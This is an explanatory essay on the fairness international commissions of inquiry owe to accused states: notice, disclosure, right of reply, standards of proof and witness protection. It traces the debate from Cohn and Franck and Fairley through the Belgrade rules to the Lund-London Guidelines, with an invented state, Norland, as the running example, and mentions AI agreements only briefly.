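# Due process for accused states in international fact-finding and commissions of inquiry, and its use in judging AI agreements

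## What international inquiries do and why fairness to the accused state matters

International fact-finding is the investigation of a state's conduct by people who do not answer to that state. Its best-known form is the commission of inquiry, a temporary body that investigates alleged violations of international law and reports on them, but is not a court. Some of these bodies are called "fact-finding missions", but the name makes no practical difference. Due process here means the fairness that investigators owe to the accused state, the state whose conduct they are examining. It concerns whether they tell the state what the allegations are, let it see and answer the evidence, and are open to persuasion. Governments and lawyers have argued about this mostly in connection with human rights and war crimes. The same questions would come up under any AI agreement, meaning an international agreement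 that limits or conditions the development or use of AI, if one party accused another of breaking it.

### Who investigates states

The oldest kind of international inquiry is a panel that the disputing states set up by consent. The Hague Convention of 1899 had a chapter on such panels, and Alston (2024) notes in *International Human Rights* that the convention's drafters carefully protected the governments concerned. They excluded disputes that touched a state's honour or vital interests, limited the report to a statement of facts, and left the states free to decide what to do with it.

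In 1919 the founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO) provided for commissions to examine persistent violations of labour rights by member states. The ILO has used this power only 14 times, but Alston considers its procedure rigorous enough to serve as a reference point. Many later treaties have standing compliance bodies that decide whether a party has kept its obligations, and some of these bodies can impose penalties for breaches.

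Non-governmental organisations do far more fact-finding than anyone else. Amnesty International began its country missions in 1962, Human Rights Watch followed in the early 1980s, and groups like them now publish hundreds of reports a year. Governments don't assign them this work and don't have to accept their findings.

A UN commission's findings are harder for an accused state to dismiss. Alston says this is because the state belongs to the organisation that sent the investigators, and because the investigators must be independent of every state. Outsiders are therefore less inclined to believe a government that blames the report on bias or a rival's foreign policy. The Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights have all created such commissions, but the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva, created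 most of the current ones.

### From mandate to published report

A commission begins with a mandate, a resolution in which the mandating body (the organ that creates the inquiry) sets the events, territory and period to be investigated. The mandate itself can be unfair. It may direct investigators to examine only one side of a war, or assume that the violations they are supposed to investigate took place. *Navigating between principle and pragmatism* (Harwood, 2018) treats both as questions about the mandate's impartiality.

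Commission members are often former judges or academics who work unpaid, supported by a paid secretariat from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The members decide which methods to use and which law to apply. They start with human rights law, and commissions on armed conflicts add the laws of war. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), commissions also increasingly use criminal law to decide whether violations amount to war crimes or crimes against humanity and who may have committed them.

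Evidence comes from interviews, documents, satellite images, forensic work and, if the state lets the team in, site visits. The team compares accounts, drafts its findings and in some cases puts the allegations to the government before it publishes. OHCHR's handbook, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), follows roughly the same order and ends with recommendations and follow-up.

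The recent inquiry into el-Fasher, a city in Darfur, went through most of these steps. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's government, took the city in October 2025. In November the Human Rights Council held a special session and ordered, without a vote, an investigation of the reported mass killings there, according to Reuters' *UN rights council adopts fact-finding mission in emergency session on Sudan* (2025). The UN's existing fact-finding mission for Sudan investigated and concluded that the assault bore the hallmarks of genocide, as Power reports in *Sudan* (2026) for Human Rights Watch.

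In September 2026 the mission returned to the Council with a report on the wider war. It asked for the arms embargo on Darfur to cover the whole country, and Sudan's government objected to equating the two warring parties, according to Dabanga's *UN Human Rights Council urged to widen Sudan arms embargo* (2026). The United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) lists Sudan's delegate as the speaker for the "country concerned", directly after the mission's chair. A state can contest a report at this stage, but it is too late to correct a mistake in it.

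### UN inquiries in 2026

OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025) lists ten Human Rights Council investigations that the office supported in the first half of 2025. They concerned Belarus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iran, Nicaragua, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Ukraine, Venezuela, and the Occupied Palestinian Territory together with Israel. At least eight had business before the Council in 2026: five commissions, two fact-finding missions and a group of experts.

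In March, the Human Rights Council renewed the commissions on South Sudan, Syria and Ukraine and the expert group on Belarus for a year each (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions*, 2026). It also asked the commission on the Palestinian territory and Israel for a report on arms transfers to Israel. GICJ, a human rights group, lists an oral update from the commission on eastern Congo in its report on the summer session. In October, the Council extended the Venezuela mission until 2028 (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Faces 2 More Years of UN Mission Scrutiny*, 2026) by 25 votes to 5, with 17 abstentions (ISHR, *Human Rights Council renews essential UN investigative mandates on Venezuela*, 2026). The Sudan mission got another year by 28 votes to 10, with nine abstentions (allAfrica, *Sudan*, 2026).

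Three other bodies, for Syria, Myanmar and Afghanistan, instead collect evidence and build case files for prosecutors. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (2026) issued its eighth report in July. The Afghan body is new, and CIVICUS Lens' *System under strain* describes a plan for it to work closely with the International Criminal Court.

Many of these bodies are badly short of staff because UN member states have paid their dues late or not at all. Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work* (2026) attributes around 95 per cent of the shortfall to the United States, and reports that in February many investigative bodies had only 30 to 60 per cent of their planned staff. In Ukrinform's *Secretariat of UN inquiry commission on Ukraine shrunk over liquidity crisis*, a member of the Ukraine commission says its secretariat has shrunk from 24 people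 to 13 and cannot replace anyone who leaves. The Council created the Congo commission in February 2025 at the Congolese authorities' request, but a year later neither it nor the Afghan body had been able to start, according to Swissinfo's *Twenty years after its creation, the Human Rights Council is under pressure* (2026).

Some work has not happened. In August 2025 Navi Pillay, then head of the commission on the Palestinian territory and Israel, wrote that it could not hire the staff for two reports the Council had ordered, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported. Both mandates lapsed. In March 2026 the Council again requested one of the reports, on arms transfers, which is now due two years later.

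The deputy High Commissioner, Nada Al-Nashif, told states in February that every investigative mechanism had cut back its interviews and the scope of its investigations; ISHR's *UN financial crisis* collects this and similar statements. The cuts hurt both victims and accused states. A team that conducts fewer interviews has fewer chances to discover that a witness was wrong, and it needs staff to read and check a government's reply. Meanwhile, Swissinfo reports that some of the authoritarian states that used to object to these inquiries on grounds of sovereignty now also object to their cost.

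### What fairness consists of

Suppose that a commission is investigating an invented state, Norland, which a neighbour accuses of shelling a market on 3 May.

*Notice* means telling the accused state what the allegation is, early enough and in enough detail for it to answer. Norland can't easily answer a letter that mentions only "attacks on civilians". If the letter gives the date, the market and the artillery unit, Norland can look up where the unit was. *Disclosure* means letting the state see the evidence, in full, in summary or with the sources hidden. The commission might hand over a satellite picture of the guns but only a summary of what two villagers saw, because the villagers still live where Norland could harm them. The *right of reply* is the chance to answer allegations or draft findings before they become final, and to have the answer recorded. Norland might send logs that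 place the unit sixty kilometres away. The commission would have to address the logs, even if it didn't believe them.

The *standard of proof* is how sure the commission must be before it states something as a finding. UN inquiries commonly look for "reasonable grounds to believe", meaning reliable information, consistent with other material, that would lead a prudent person to believe the event occurred. A stricter body might ask whether Norland more likely than not fired the shells, a standard lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Accounts from two villagers and a photograph could meet the first standard but not the second.

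*Impartiality* and *independence* are easy to confuse. An impartial investigator has not prejudged the case and favours neither side, in fact or in appearance. An independent investigator takes no instructions from a government or any other interested party. A commissioner who has published an article calling Norland's generals murderers may be independent, but Norland has reason to doubt her impartiality. Her colleague who takes orders from the neighbour's foreign ministry lacks independence, even if he has never expressed an opinion about the case.

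### Where a duty to be fair to a state could come from

It is tempting to give the accused state the rights of a criminal defendant and leave it there. The law does not really support that. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the subject, the right to a fair trial belongs to individuals, and states are the ones who owe it. There are sensible reasons for this. A defendant is one person facing a government that can lock him up. A state cannot go to prison, it has lawyers and diplomats, and it often controls the scene, the documents and the safety of the witnesses. Nor does a commission try anybody. (An official whom a report names is in a different position, since he is an individual and has fair-trial rights of his own if a prosecutor takes up the case.)

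So the duty needs another source, and treaty text is the firmest. If an agreement sets out how to handle accusations under it, the accused party can cite the relevant article. Human Rights Council commissions usually have no such text, only the resolution that created them.

In 1991 the General Assembly adopted a declaration on UN fact-finding that fills part of the gap. Under the declaration, missions should be impartial, and the states directly concerned should have a chance to give their views at every stage. But it is not binding, and the Assembly wrote it for fact-finding on peace and security, so a human rights commission can use it only as guidance.

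The rule that a judge must hear both sides appears in practically every legal system, and the Statute of the International Court of Justice counts such general principles of law as a source of international law. It is less clear how far the rule applies to commissions of inquiry, because it developed for people who decide cases, and a commission can argue that it decides nothing. That argument was stronger when commissions stuck to facts. Frédéric Mégret, a legal scholar whose essay Alston reprints, warns that fact-finders who also make legal assessments can be accused of "adjudication lite", meaning that they apply a legal label without the legal discussion and formal procedure that courts require.

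The last source is the need to be credible. Mégret argues that a finding differs from an opinion partly because of the method behind it, and that an investigation without a real exchange between the sides blurs the difference. A state's refusal to take part weakens the authority of the result, even though it may seem to make the investigators' job easier. The need for credibility applies to every inquiry, whatever its legal basis, and probably has the most influence in practice. But it gives the accused state nothing to enforce if investigators skip the hearing because they expect the public to believe them anyway.

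### What a report can lead to

A commission of inquiry cannot order anyone to do anything, but others act on its reports. Governments draw on them when choosing sanctions targets, and lawyers use the reports and the underlying evidence to start or support court cases, as Human Rights Watch describes. Evidence from Council investigations has helped in the trials of Syrian torturers in Europe, according to Swissinfo.

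An inquiry can have consequences for a country's most senior leaders. In early 2005, a commission requested by the Security Council recommended that the Council refer the situation in Darfur to the International Criminal Court. The Council did so within months, and in 2009 the court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president. Loss of standing is harder to measure, but if the UN finds that a government committed atrocities, other states will probably raise the finding in later negotiations.

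If a commission's finding is wrong, sanctions may fall on people who did nothing, the real culprit escapes attention, and the next commission has a harder time persuading anyone. The risk is real. Mégret cites a suggestion that as many as half of the testimonies before international criminal tribunals are unreliable, even though those witnesses speak under oath and face cross-examination, which witnesses before a commission generally do not.

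When an inquiry misses a violation, the victims lose a record of what happened and the prospect of redress, and the abuse may continue. Mégret mentions Rwanda and Darfur as cases in which governments justified doing nothing by pointing to the failure to establish that genocide was under way. Under a treaty that limits a weapon or a technology, a missed violation also gives the party that cheated an advantage over those that complied.

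A protection against one of these errors can make the other more likely. If the commission gives Norland the villagers' names, Norland has a better chance of exposing a false witness, but the next truthful one may not come forward. People who weigh the two errors differently want different rules. Advocates of court-like protections argue that if a report can damage a state much as a judgment would, the investigators should follow something close to a court's procedure. Defenders of flexible inquiry answer that a commission is not a court and often faces a hostile government, so it must be free to adapt its methods and conceal its witnesses' identities. Others want the accused state to agree to the procedure in advance, arguing that a government finds it hardest to reject a result when it has accepted the rules.

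## The case for court-like protections

Haim Cohn, a justice of Israel's Supreme Court, argued in the International Commission of Jurists' *The Review* (1977) that investigators should treat an accused state much as a court treats a defendant. He complained that UN bodies picked investigators for political reasons and expected them to confirm the charges rather than test them. Confirming them was easy, he said, since the accused state usually refused to take part and the accusers only had to repeat themselves. But few governments respected the results, least of all the accused ones. States that had committed violations went on denying and committing them, while the enemies of states that had not went on alleging them.

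Someone who cared only about the victims could accept that argument, because a government's allies would probably find its denials less convincing if neutral investigators had heard its side and still found against it.

### The rights Cohn would give a state

Norland, the invented state accused of shelling a market, would first receive notice of the complaint and of the plan to investigate it. It could then object to the inquiry on the grounds, for example, that its own courts were still dealing with the shelling, that an independent inquiry had already examined it, or that Norland had admitted the attack and could show that it had punished the officers. The mandating body could overrule these objections, but only after considering them. Cohn wanted a hearing this early because a resolution that sets up an inquiry already implies that there is a case to answer. Cohn's reasons also included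 the fact that a state without powerful allies at the UN cannot stop a majority from passing such a resolution.

The investigators would have to be independent and impartial. Cohn argued that states should have this protection, as individuals do before a tribunal under Article 10 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An official accused by witnesses would have a lawyer and could confront them. He could also cross-examine them if his country's law treated cross-examination as a fundamental right. Newspaper reports could help justify opening an inquiry, but investigators could not base a finding mainly on them, however good the newspaper. Cohn preferred evidence that a government would struggle to disown, such as its laws, its official statements and the final judgments of its courts.

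Norland would see the draft findings and comment on them before publication. If it had begun to correct the problem, the public would have to learn of that along with the findings. No organisation could impose sanctions on Norland until investigators had proved the violation in this way.

In exchange, Norland would have to let the investigators in, help them collect evidence and make its officials available for questioning. If it refused, the investigators could draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a reason to believe the withheld evidence would have hurt Norland's case.

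Cohn meant most of this for allegations about particular incidents. He thought a state that writes racial discrimination into its laws has already admitted it, so investigators have little left to establish. Many of today's commissions examine mass violations that the government denies, which fit neither description. Because the facts are in dispute, Cohn's reasons for a hearing seem to apply. But a war can involve hundreds of incidents, and a full hearing on each could take years.

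Cohn, an Israeli judge, was not neutral. In 1968 the General Assembly had created a committee to investigate Israel's treatment of people in the territories it occupied, and Israel rejected both the committee and its findings. His argument doesn't depend on who made it, but a comparison of several organisations is better evidence than a complaint by a judge from one accused state.

### The UN, UNESCO and the ILO compared

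Franck and Fairley (1980), in *Procedural Due Process in Human Rights Fact-Finding by International Agencies*, observed that most international organisations are unable or reluctant to enforce the law and increasingly investigate instead. They tested the fairness of these investigations at five stages: the choice of subject, the choice of investigators, the terms of reference (the mandate), the procedure, and the organisation's use of the facts. A failure at an early stage is hard to repair later. For example, if the mandate covers only one side's conduct in a war, the report will be one-sided even if the hearings are fair.

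The UN did badly from the first stage. Franck and Fairley cite an American observer who described a double standard in 1966. The UN gave people with complaints about South Africa a hearing and sent their testimony to 117 member states and nearly 200 libraries, but it told most people with complaints about their own governments that it could not help. In 1967 the Commission on Human Rights, the Human Rights Council's predecessor, created a group of experts on South Africa and filled most of its seats with government officials. Three were diplomats at their countries' UN missions, and a fourth was a law professor working at Peru's embassy in Washington.

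Under its mandate, the 1968 committee on Israel could examine Israel's conduct but not Israel's charge that some Arab states treated their Jewish populations worse. It also reached conclusions about named individuals from the evidence of Arab witnesses, and Israel's defenders published detailed rebuttals only afterwards. Franck and Fairley take this last criticism from two accounts sympathetic to Israel, one of which they call "unabashedly pro-Israeli", so it needs some caution.

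The criticism seems to have had some effect. In a report of October 1971, the committee refused for the first time to accept uncorroborated accounts of treatment in detention at face value. Franck and Fairley read this as an attempt by the committee to tighten its rules. The committee had also recommended that the Red Cross take over its monitoring, but the General Assembly did not act on this.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, had trouble with the later stages. In 1977 Israel agreed to receive a UNESCO mission on schools and cultural life in the occupied territories. A senior UNESCO official wrote to Israel that one participant, a professor of Arab languages and literature, would only assist the mission, but the Director-General's report later listed her as a full member. The Director-General also did not give UNESCO's executive board a letter from the head of the mission,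 on the grounds that it contained personal reflections and no useful information.

The members' reports were mixed. One noted that the West Bank had no Arab university before 1967 and now had four institutions of higher learning. Another, according to the New York Times, concluded that Israel's policy seemed to come from security concerns rather than a deliberate wish to undermine Arab culture. In November 1978 a committee of UNESCO's General Conference voted 64 to 4, with 26 abstentions, for a text that 19 Arab states had endorsed. A balanced finding does little to protect an accused state if officials choose which papers the delegates see and the delegates then vote as they had already intended.

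The ILO fared much better. In the early 1960s Ghana complained that Portugal was using forced labour in its African colonies, and the ILO appointed a commission of inquiry. Its members swore an oath of impartiality. They consulted both governments about the arrangements but were not bound by their views, and they included the full text of their 14-paragraph decision on procedure in the report. Portugal promised them complete freedom of movement in Angola and Mozambique. The commission based its route on the allegations, told the authorities where it was going only shortly before each visit, and often spoke to workers with no manager or official present.

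The ILO's constitution also allows an appeal, which UN commissions lack. A government that rejects an ILO commission's recommendations can take the complaint to the International Court of Justice, which can uphold, change or reverse the findings.

It is harder to tell how much of the ILO's success comes from its procedure. The ILO's members promise in its constitution to give a commission the relevant information they hold. Employers and workers fill half the seats on its Governing Body, so governments alone do not control it. Questions about working hours or trade unions are also usually less politically sensitive than those about a military occupation. Any of these could explain why Portugal cooperated and later used the same procedure against Liberia.

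Good procedure also did not stop a government with something to hide from obstructing an inquiry. An ILO panel on trade unions visited Chile under its military government in the 1970s and asked to interview prisoners. In several cases the authorities had moved the prisoner elsewhere, and they gave climate as the reason for one of the transfers.

### Attempts to write the rules down

In 1968 an international human rights conference in Tehran asked for model rules that any UN inquiry could use. The UN Secretary-General issued a draft of 25 rules in 1970. Under the draft, according to the United Nations' *Training Manual on Human Rights Monitoring*, an accused state could appoint a representative, submit evidence and question witnesses. Witnesses would testify under oath, and the investigators would swear to act "honourably, faithfully, impartially and conscientiously".

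The draft's procedure fell short of a criminal trial. The investigators could admit any evidence and decide how to use it. The state had no say in the agenda and could not obstruct the attendance of witnesses. But the right to question witnesses went further than what most commissions have allowed since. Norland's lawyer could have asked the two villagers where they were standing and how they knew whose guns they heard. The inquiry could not drop this right on its own. Franck and Fairley note that it needed specific authority from the mandating body to modify the rules.

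Governments sent in comments, and by 1974 a working group of five members of the Commission on Human Rights had produced a much shorter text that left out most of the detail on evidence. Harwood contrasts seven rules in the 1970 draft with a single one in the revision, and finds that the later text gave no guidance on witness testimony. The working group also narrowed a rule on the investigators to cover only those who served in an individual capacity, which excluded government representatives, whose impartiality was most in doubt. Franck and Fairley concluded that for anyone who cared about credibility and due process, "the model rules are not the answer".

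Writers still disagree about whether the UN's Economic and Social Council, the Commission's parent body, adopted this shorter text. The training manual says it did, as does the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *The UN Commission of Inquiry on the Gaza Conflict* (2015), which cites the manual. Harwood says it did not.

The records support Harwood's account. The draft resolution in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Thirtieth Session* (1974) only "takes note" of the working group's reports and brings them to the attention of UN bodies that deal with human rights. The UN Economic and Social Council's *1899th meeting* (1974) records that the Council passed Resolution 1870 (LVI) without a vote on 17 May, and that China did not join the consensus. The confusion probably began because the Council adopted a resolution about the rules without adopting the rules themselves. No inquiry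 had to follow them, although, according to the manual, later commissions used the 1970 draft as a framework for their own rules.

The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers outside the UN, tried next. At a meeting in Belgrade in August 1980, it approved a set of minimum rules by consensus. *The Belgrade Minimal Rules of Procedure for International Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Franck, 1981) presented them to American lawyers. Several of the rules would have prevented the failures that Franck and Fairley had described.

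The terms of reference must be objective, and neither they nor the resolution creating the mission may prejudge its findings. Members must have a reputation for integrity, impartiality, competence and objectivity, and must serve in a personal capacity, which excludes diplomats who represent their governments. The organisation should consult the accused state about whom to appoint where possible. It cannot replace the chair or the rapporteur during the mission except for incapacity or gross misbehaviour, and it can add members only to fill a vacancy. UNESCO's promotion of an assistant to full member would probably have broken that last rule.

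Under the Belgrade rules, the mission should have enough staff to collect information independently, and it may withhold anything that would endanger a witness. It sends its draft findings of fact to the accused state and allows a reasonable time for comments. The state therefore has a firm right of reply, but disclosure is limited. Norland would learn what the commission intended to say about the market, but perhaps not who had supplied the information.

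The General Assembly's 1991 declaration on fact-finding is the only one of these texts that the UN's member states adopted, and it has the least detail on procedure. Paragraph 25 requires missions to be impartial and stay within their mandates. Members may not take instructions from any government, and must keep the information they gather confidential even after the mission ends. Paragraph 26 lets the states concerned give their views at every stage. If the results are made public, those states' views should be too, if they wish.

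Paragraph 27 applies only where a mission holds hearings, and calls for appropriate rules of procedure to make them fair, but leaves those rules to the mission. These paragraphs give the accused state no right to question witnesses or see a draft. One could argue that a state cannot express its views "at all stages" unless it knows what the investigators are about to conclude, but the declaration doesn't state this explicitly. The UN human rights office published new model rules in 2015, based on the 1970 draft, and these also leave most working methods to each commission.

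### Whether a damaging report calls for a trial

Bisset (2017) makes the modern version of the case in *Commissions of inquiry and procedural fairness*, arguing that each commission should have robust safeguards in place before it starts work, because this would make its findings more reliable and credible. Commissions have become more frequent and prominent, but they still work to different standards and have no single set of guidelines. Cherif Bassiouni, who chaired the UN commission on the former Yugoslavia, had complained in 2001 that after fifty years of practice the UN had no standard operating procedure for fact-finding missions. Harwood also cites Michelle Martin and Leticia Villarreal Sosa, who argue that without a standard method commissions often use flawed ones, reach wrong conclusions and damage their relations with governments.

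Setting rules in advance helps even if they are not especially generous to the accused state. If a commission writes its procedure after it has met the government and heard the first witnesses, the state can suspect it of choosing rules to suit the result, and the commission may be tempted to do so.

Commissions of inquiry cannot issue binding orders, so the usual argument for giving accused states court-like protections is that a commission's report may hurt a state as badly as a judgment would. That is true of some reports, such as the one that preceded the arrest warrant for Sudan's president. But a prosecutor must prove the case again before judges who hear the defence, so a commission's mistake can start a criminal case without deciding how it ends. If the court hearing is fair, it is less obvious that the commission needed to hold one as well.

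Sanctions and loss of reputation are different, because governments can impose sanctions on the strength of a report without hearing anyone, and nobody holds a later hearing about a state's reputation. A UN commission has usually dissolved or moved on by the time a mistake is found, and the state has no court to appeal to. The commission may therefore offer the state its only fair hearing. Cohn's proposal to require proof before any sanction would help, but it leaves open who must do the proving, so the governments imposing the sanctions could hold the hearing instead of the commission.

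A commission's report can also harm people it does not accuse. Hala Khoury-Bisharat (2019) found that the UN's 2009 mission on the Gaza conflict caused a severe backlash against human rights organisations in Israel. This is good evidence that a report can have serious effects even if it is not legally binding. It supports trial-like procedure less strongly, because Israel had refused to cooperate with the mission and would not have used many of the rights that a trial offers.

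A UN commission's findings have an official standing that Amnesty International's lack, and it seems reasonable to ask more of investigators who have that authority, even if they have no power to punish. Harm to the accused state cannot be the only reason for court-like protections, because an investigation by Amnesty or a newspaper can damage a government just as much, and hardly anyone thinks Amnesty must let the government cross-examine its sources.

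How much more protection an accused state should get is a separate question. English judges faced nearly the same one in the *Pergamon Press* case of 1970, which concerned government inspectors who were investigating a publishing company. The inspectors could only write a report, but it might ruin the directors' reputations or lead to prosecutions. The directors refused to answer questions unless they could read the evidence against them and cross-examine the witnesses. The Court of Appeal held that the inspectors had to act fairly, and that before criticising anyone they must tell him the substance of the criticism and let him answer it. It did not require the inspectors to let the directors read the transcripts or cross-examine the witnesses.

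That decision concerned individuals under one country's law, so it does not bind a UN commission, but its reasoning applies quite well to one. The severity of the consequences is a strong reason for notice and a right of reply, which prevent many mistakes and take the investigators a few letters and some weeks. It is a weaker reason for letting a state question witnesses, because the burden of questioning falls mostly on the witnesses. Bisset, who compared commissions of inquiry with truth commissions (national bodies that investigate past abuses), also concludes that fairness can be hard to achieve without compromising other parts of a mandate.

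Commissions, unlike courts, cannot compel people to attend. Cohn admitted that most states would refuse to cooperate with an inquiry into their own violations even if it followed every rule he proposed. In that case, he would rely on the state's own documents, its court records, reports by trustworthy observers and material from bodies such as the Red Cross. A commission can still send an absent government the allegations, the draft and a deadline for comments. But it could hold only a limited trial without the defendant, and if it has to wait for the government to attend, the government can prevent a finding by staying away.

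## The case for flexible inquiry that protects witnesses

Defenders of flexible inquiry think court procedure should be rejected, if only because it lets a government block a finding by refusing to take part. Alston notes that a government can capture, divert or muzzle most domestic inquiries, and that an international inquiry is a way around this. That advantage is mostly lost if the international investigators need the same government's help at every step.

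Defenders of flexible inquiry accept that investigators should be impartial, listen to the accused state and check what they hear. They object to rights that the state can use to delay the work or identify witnesses.

### Working without the accused state

OHCHR's 2015 handbook describes how governments and armed groups have obstructed commissions by refusing to talk, withholding documents, keeping investigators out of the country or intimidating possible witnesses. Suppose Norland had a right to question every witness before the commission could use the testimony. Norland could delay appointing a lawyer for months, insist on hearings in its capital and count on the villagers being too frightened to travel there. The commission would then have to drop the villagers' evidence or break its own rules.

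UN investigators have instead gathered evidence without governments' cooperation. The 2009 mission on the Gaza conflict and OHCHR's own 2011 mission on Syria met witnesses in neighbouring countries or invited them to testify abroad. They also relied more on official statements and on informal contacts who could explain the authorities' position. The Gaza mission conducted 188 individual interviews, some by telephone, and investigated 36 incidents.

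OHCHR correctly notes that a lack of cooperation has not stopped commissions from reaching conclusions, but this doesn't show whether the conclusions were right. A commission that cannot enter a country hears mostly from people who have left it, and many of them will have suffered under the government or supported its opponents. Satellite images and the government's own statements can correct for some of the resulting bias.

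Defenders also point out that trials take a long time. In March 2011 the Human Rights Council created a commission on Côte d'Ivoire and asked for its report by June, which left about six weeks to investigate and write. No court could hear a case about a civil conflict in six weeks. But the Council chose that deadline, and OHCHR cites it as an unnecessary difficulty. A short deadline is a poor reason to refuse a state a hearing if the mandating body could have allowed more time.

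A better argument is that a commission does not convict anyone. Most commissions don't name the people they suspect. Of those OHCHR reviewed, only the commissions on Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009) published names, and the others put them in a confidential list for the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner. The commission on Darfur withheld names because of the suspects' right to due process, its own lack of prosecutorial powers and the danger to witnesses. This removes much of the case for giving individual officials a lawyer and a chance to cross-examine, but it doesn't weaken the case for giving the state such protections, because every report names the state.

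The argument is also weaker when judges use a commission's findings. *Quality Control in Fact-Finding* (Bergsmo and Stahn, 2020) collects essays on how investigators outside the criminal courts could work better. In a foreword, Mads Andenæs, a law professor who has led the UN's working group on arbitrary detention, recalls that the International Court of Justice relied on UN human rights experts in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. It relied on them more heavily in its 2005 judgment against Uganda.

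Andenæs also mentions The Gambia's case against Myanmar, which used a UN fact-finding mission's report. The legal scholar Michael Becker has discussed how hard it is for the court to handle information that has not been through an adversarial process. Defenders of flexible inquiry can reply that judges can give untested evidence less weight. That seems a reasonable division of labour, provided the judges know how the investigators obtained the evidence.

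### What witnesses risk

In March 2009 gunmen in Nairobi killed Oscar Kamau Kingara and John Paul Oulu, two campaigners who had given information about police killings a few weeks earlier to Alston, then the UN investigator on unlawful executions. The meeting may not have been the motive, and secrecy could have done little to protect them because they also campaigned in public. But a villager who saw artillery fire through her window has no public profile, and if the commission keeps her name secret, the army may never learn that she spoke.

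A criminal court can order protection for a frightened witness and sometimes arrange for the witness to move abroad, but a commission can do very little. OHCHR treats relocation and asylum as options for exceptional situations, and tells investigators to warn witnesses that the commission cannot guarantee their safety. The government of the country concerned has the main responsibility for protecting witnesses, and it is often the government they are accusing. The commission should ask it for a written guarantee that nobody will suffer for meeting the investigators, but Norland could sign such a guarantee and break it after the commission left.

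OHCHR's precautions are therefore mainly meant to keep contacts secret. Before a visit, the team checks how the government and its opponents have treated earlier witnesses. A trusted go-between, such as a religious leader, may bring the witness to a private place, and the investigator arrives and leaves separately. The investigator doesn't mention who else has given an interview and stores the witness's personal details apart from the interview notes. If meeting someone is too dangerous, the team should look for the same information elsewhere. If the whole visit would put sources in serious danger, the team may have to cancel it and should then say publicly where the threats came from.

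Each witness also decides how the commission may use their information and who else may see it. A witness might let the commission pass a statement to a local human rights group but not to the authorities. Even if the witness agrees to wider sharing, the commission can refuse when the risk is high. Under this approach, then, Norland has no right to see a witness's statement.

Removing a witness's name is not always enough to protect them. If only two houses overlook the place where the guns stood, a summary of what a witness saw from an upstairs window can identify the family. OHCHR tells commissions to make sure the information itself doesn't reveal the source, so in some cases Norland would learn little beyond the date, the place and the allegation.

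Wrongly trusting Norland with a witness's name is also a worse mistake than wrongly believing a hidden witness, because nobody can undo the consequences of disclosing the name. If a commission wrongly believes a witness, Norland can publish its logs and contest the finding, although its reputation may suffer in the meantime.

But secrecy can also protect liars. In Bergsmo and Stahn's book, the barrister Geoffrey Robertson warns that leaders in refugee camps coach people on what to tell investigators, sometimes to support a political faction and sometimes to strengthen asylum claims. He recommends interviewing refugees before those leaders can influence them. According to the lawyer Eva Buzo, whom Andenæs cites, investigators interviewed some of the Rohingya refugees from Myanmar in the camps at Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, several times, and people in the camps influenced which refugees the investigators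 met.

Defenders of flexible inquiry answer that investigators can test a story themselves. Under OHCHR's guidance, investigators interview each person alone, ask how that person knows what they claim, and put the same question in different ways. They then aim to find two other independent and reliable sources that agree, though one may be enough if the original source is reliable and saw the events. An investigator who sees scars that fit an account of torture can count them as corroboration.

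Allegations of sexual violence and torture may have no second source, so investigators may have to ask whether the account fits a pattern of similar incidents. This is probably the weakest part of the method, because if camp leaders have coached several people to tell similar stories, each story will appear to confirm the others. A lawyer for the accused state might not discover the coaching either, but would have a strong motive to look for it.

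The danger to witnesses is a very good reason to hide the identity of anyone the state could harm, but it doesn't justify withholding a satellite picture from Norland or refusing to tell it which artillery unit the commission suspects. Protection also takes staff. OHCHR suggests budgeting for an officer who stays in the country after the investigation to help people at risk, but an understaffed secretariat may have nobody available.

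### The Lund-London Guidelines

Private organisations have used flexible methods for longer than the UN's current commissions, and lawyers have tried to set standards for them too. The International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' body based in London, and the Raoul Wallenberg Institute, a human rights research institute in Lund, Sweden, launched the *Guidelines on International Human Rights Fact-Finding Visits and Reports* on 1 June 2009. Better known as the Lund-London Guidelines, they followed several years of work and wide consultation. Courts, tribunals and governments were citing human rights reports as evidence of the facts in them, although no agreed standard existed for producing them.

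The guidelines are written for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Paragraph 1 defines fact-finding as a mission or visit that an NGO has mandated, although the preamble invites other investigators to use the text for guidance. The guidelines are voluntary, and an accused state cannot enforce them.

Paragraph 5 forbids terms of reference that reflect "any predetermined conclusions". An NGO can obey this rule because it writes its own terms of reference, but UN commissions receive their mandates from governments. In 2006 the Human Rights Council told its commission on Lebanon to investigate "the systematic targeting and killings of civilians by Israel", which assumed that Israel had targeted civilians. The mandate did not cover attacks on Israel by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. According to OHCHR, the commission thought it had to take the opponent's conduct into account, but decided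 that investigating Hezbollah's actions in Israel would usurp the Council's powers.

Paragraph 8 requires mission members to be unbiased and to appear so. Under paragraph 32, if a member's conflict of interest comes to light during the work, the leader of the delegation informs the NGO, and the member stays out of a particular meeting or, if necessary, the rest of the mission. If the leader has the conflict, any other member may report it. The accused state can complain, but it has no formal part in the decision.

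The NGO should tell the government that the mission will take place (paragraph 27), but this notice does not cover the allegations. The delegation does not have to say whom it intends to meet (paragraph 36). If the government finds out and there are fears for someone's safety, the NGO may cancel the interview or abandon the mission, and should seek a guarantee that the person will not be harmed. The delegation should still interview all relevant parties where possible, including members of the government and judges. Norland's officials would therefore probably get a chance to speak, but they would have no more rights than anyone else the delegation interviews.

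Under paragraph 54, the delegation should try to verify alleged facts with an independent third party or in some other way, and note where it could not. The delegation then reaches conclusions "to its reasonable satisfaction" (paragraph 56). The guidelines don't define this phrase, which concerns how convinced the delegates are rather than how much evidence they need. One delegation might accept a single credible witness to the shelling where another might want three. Identifying the standards that the members used to weigh their information is good practice under paragraph 59, but not required.

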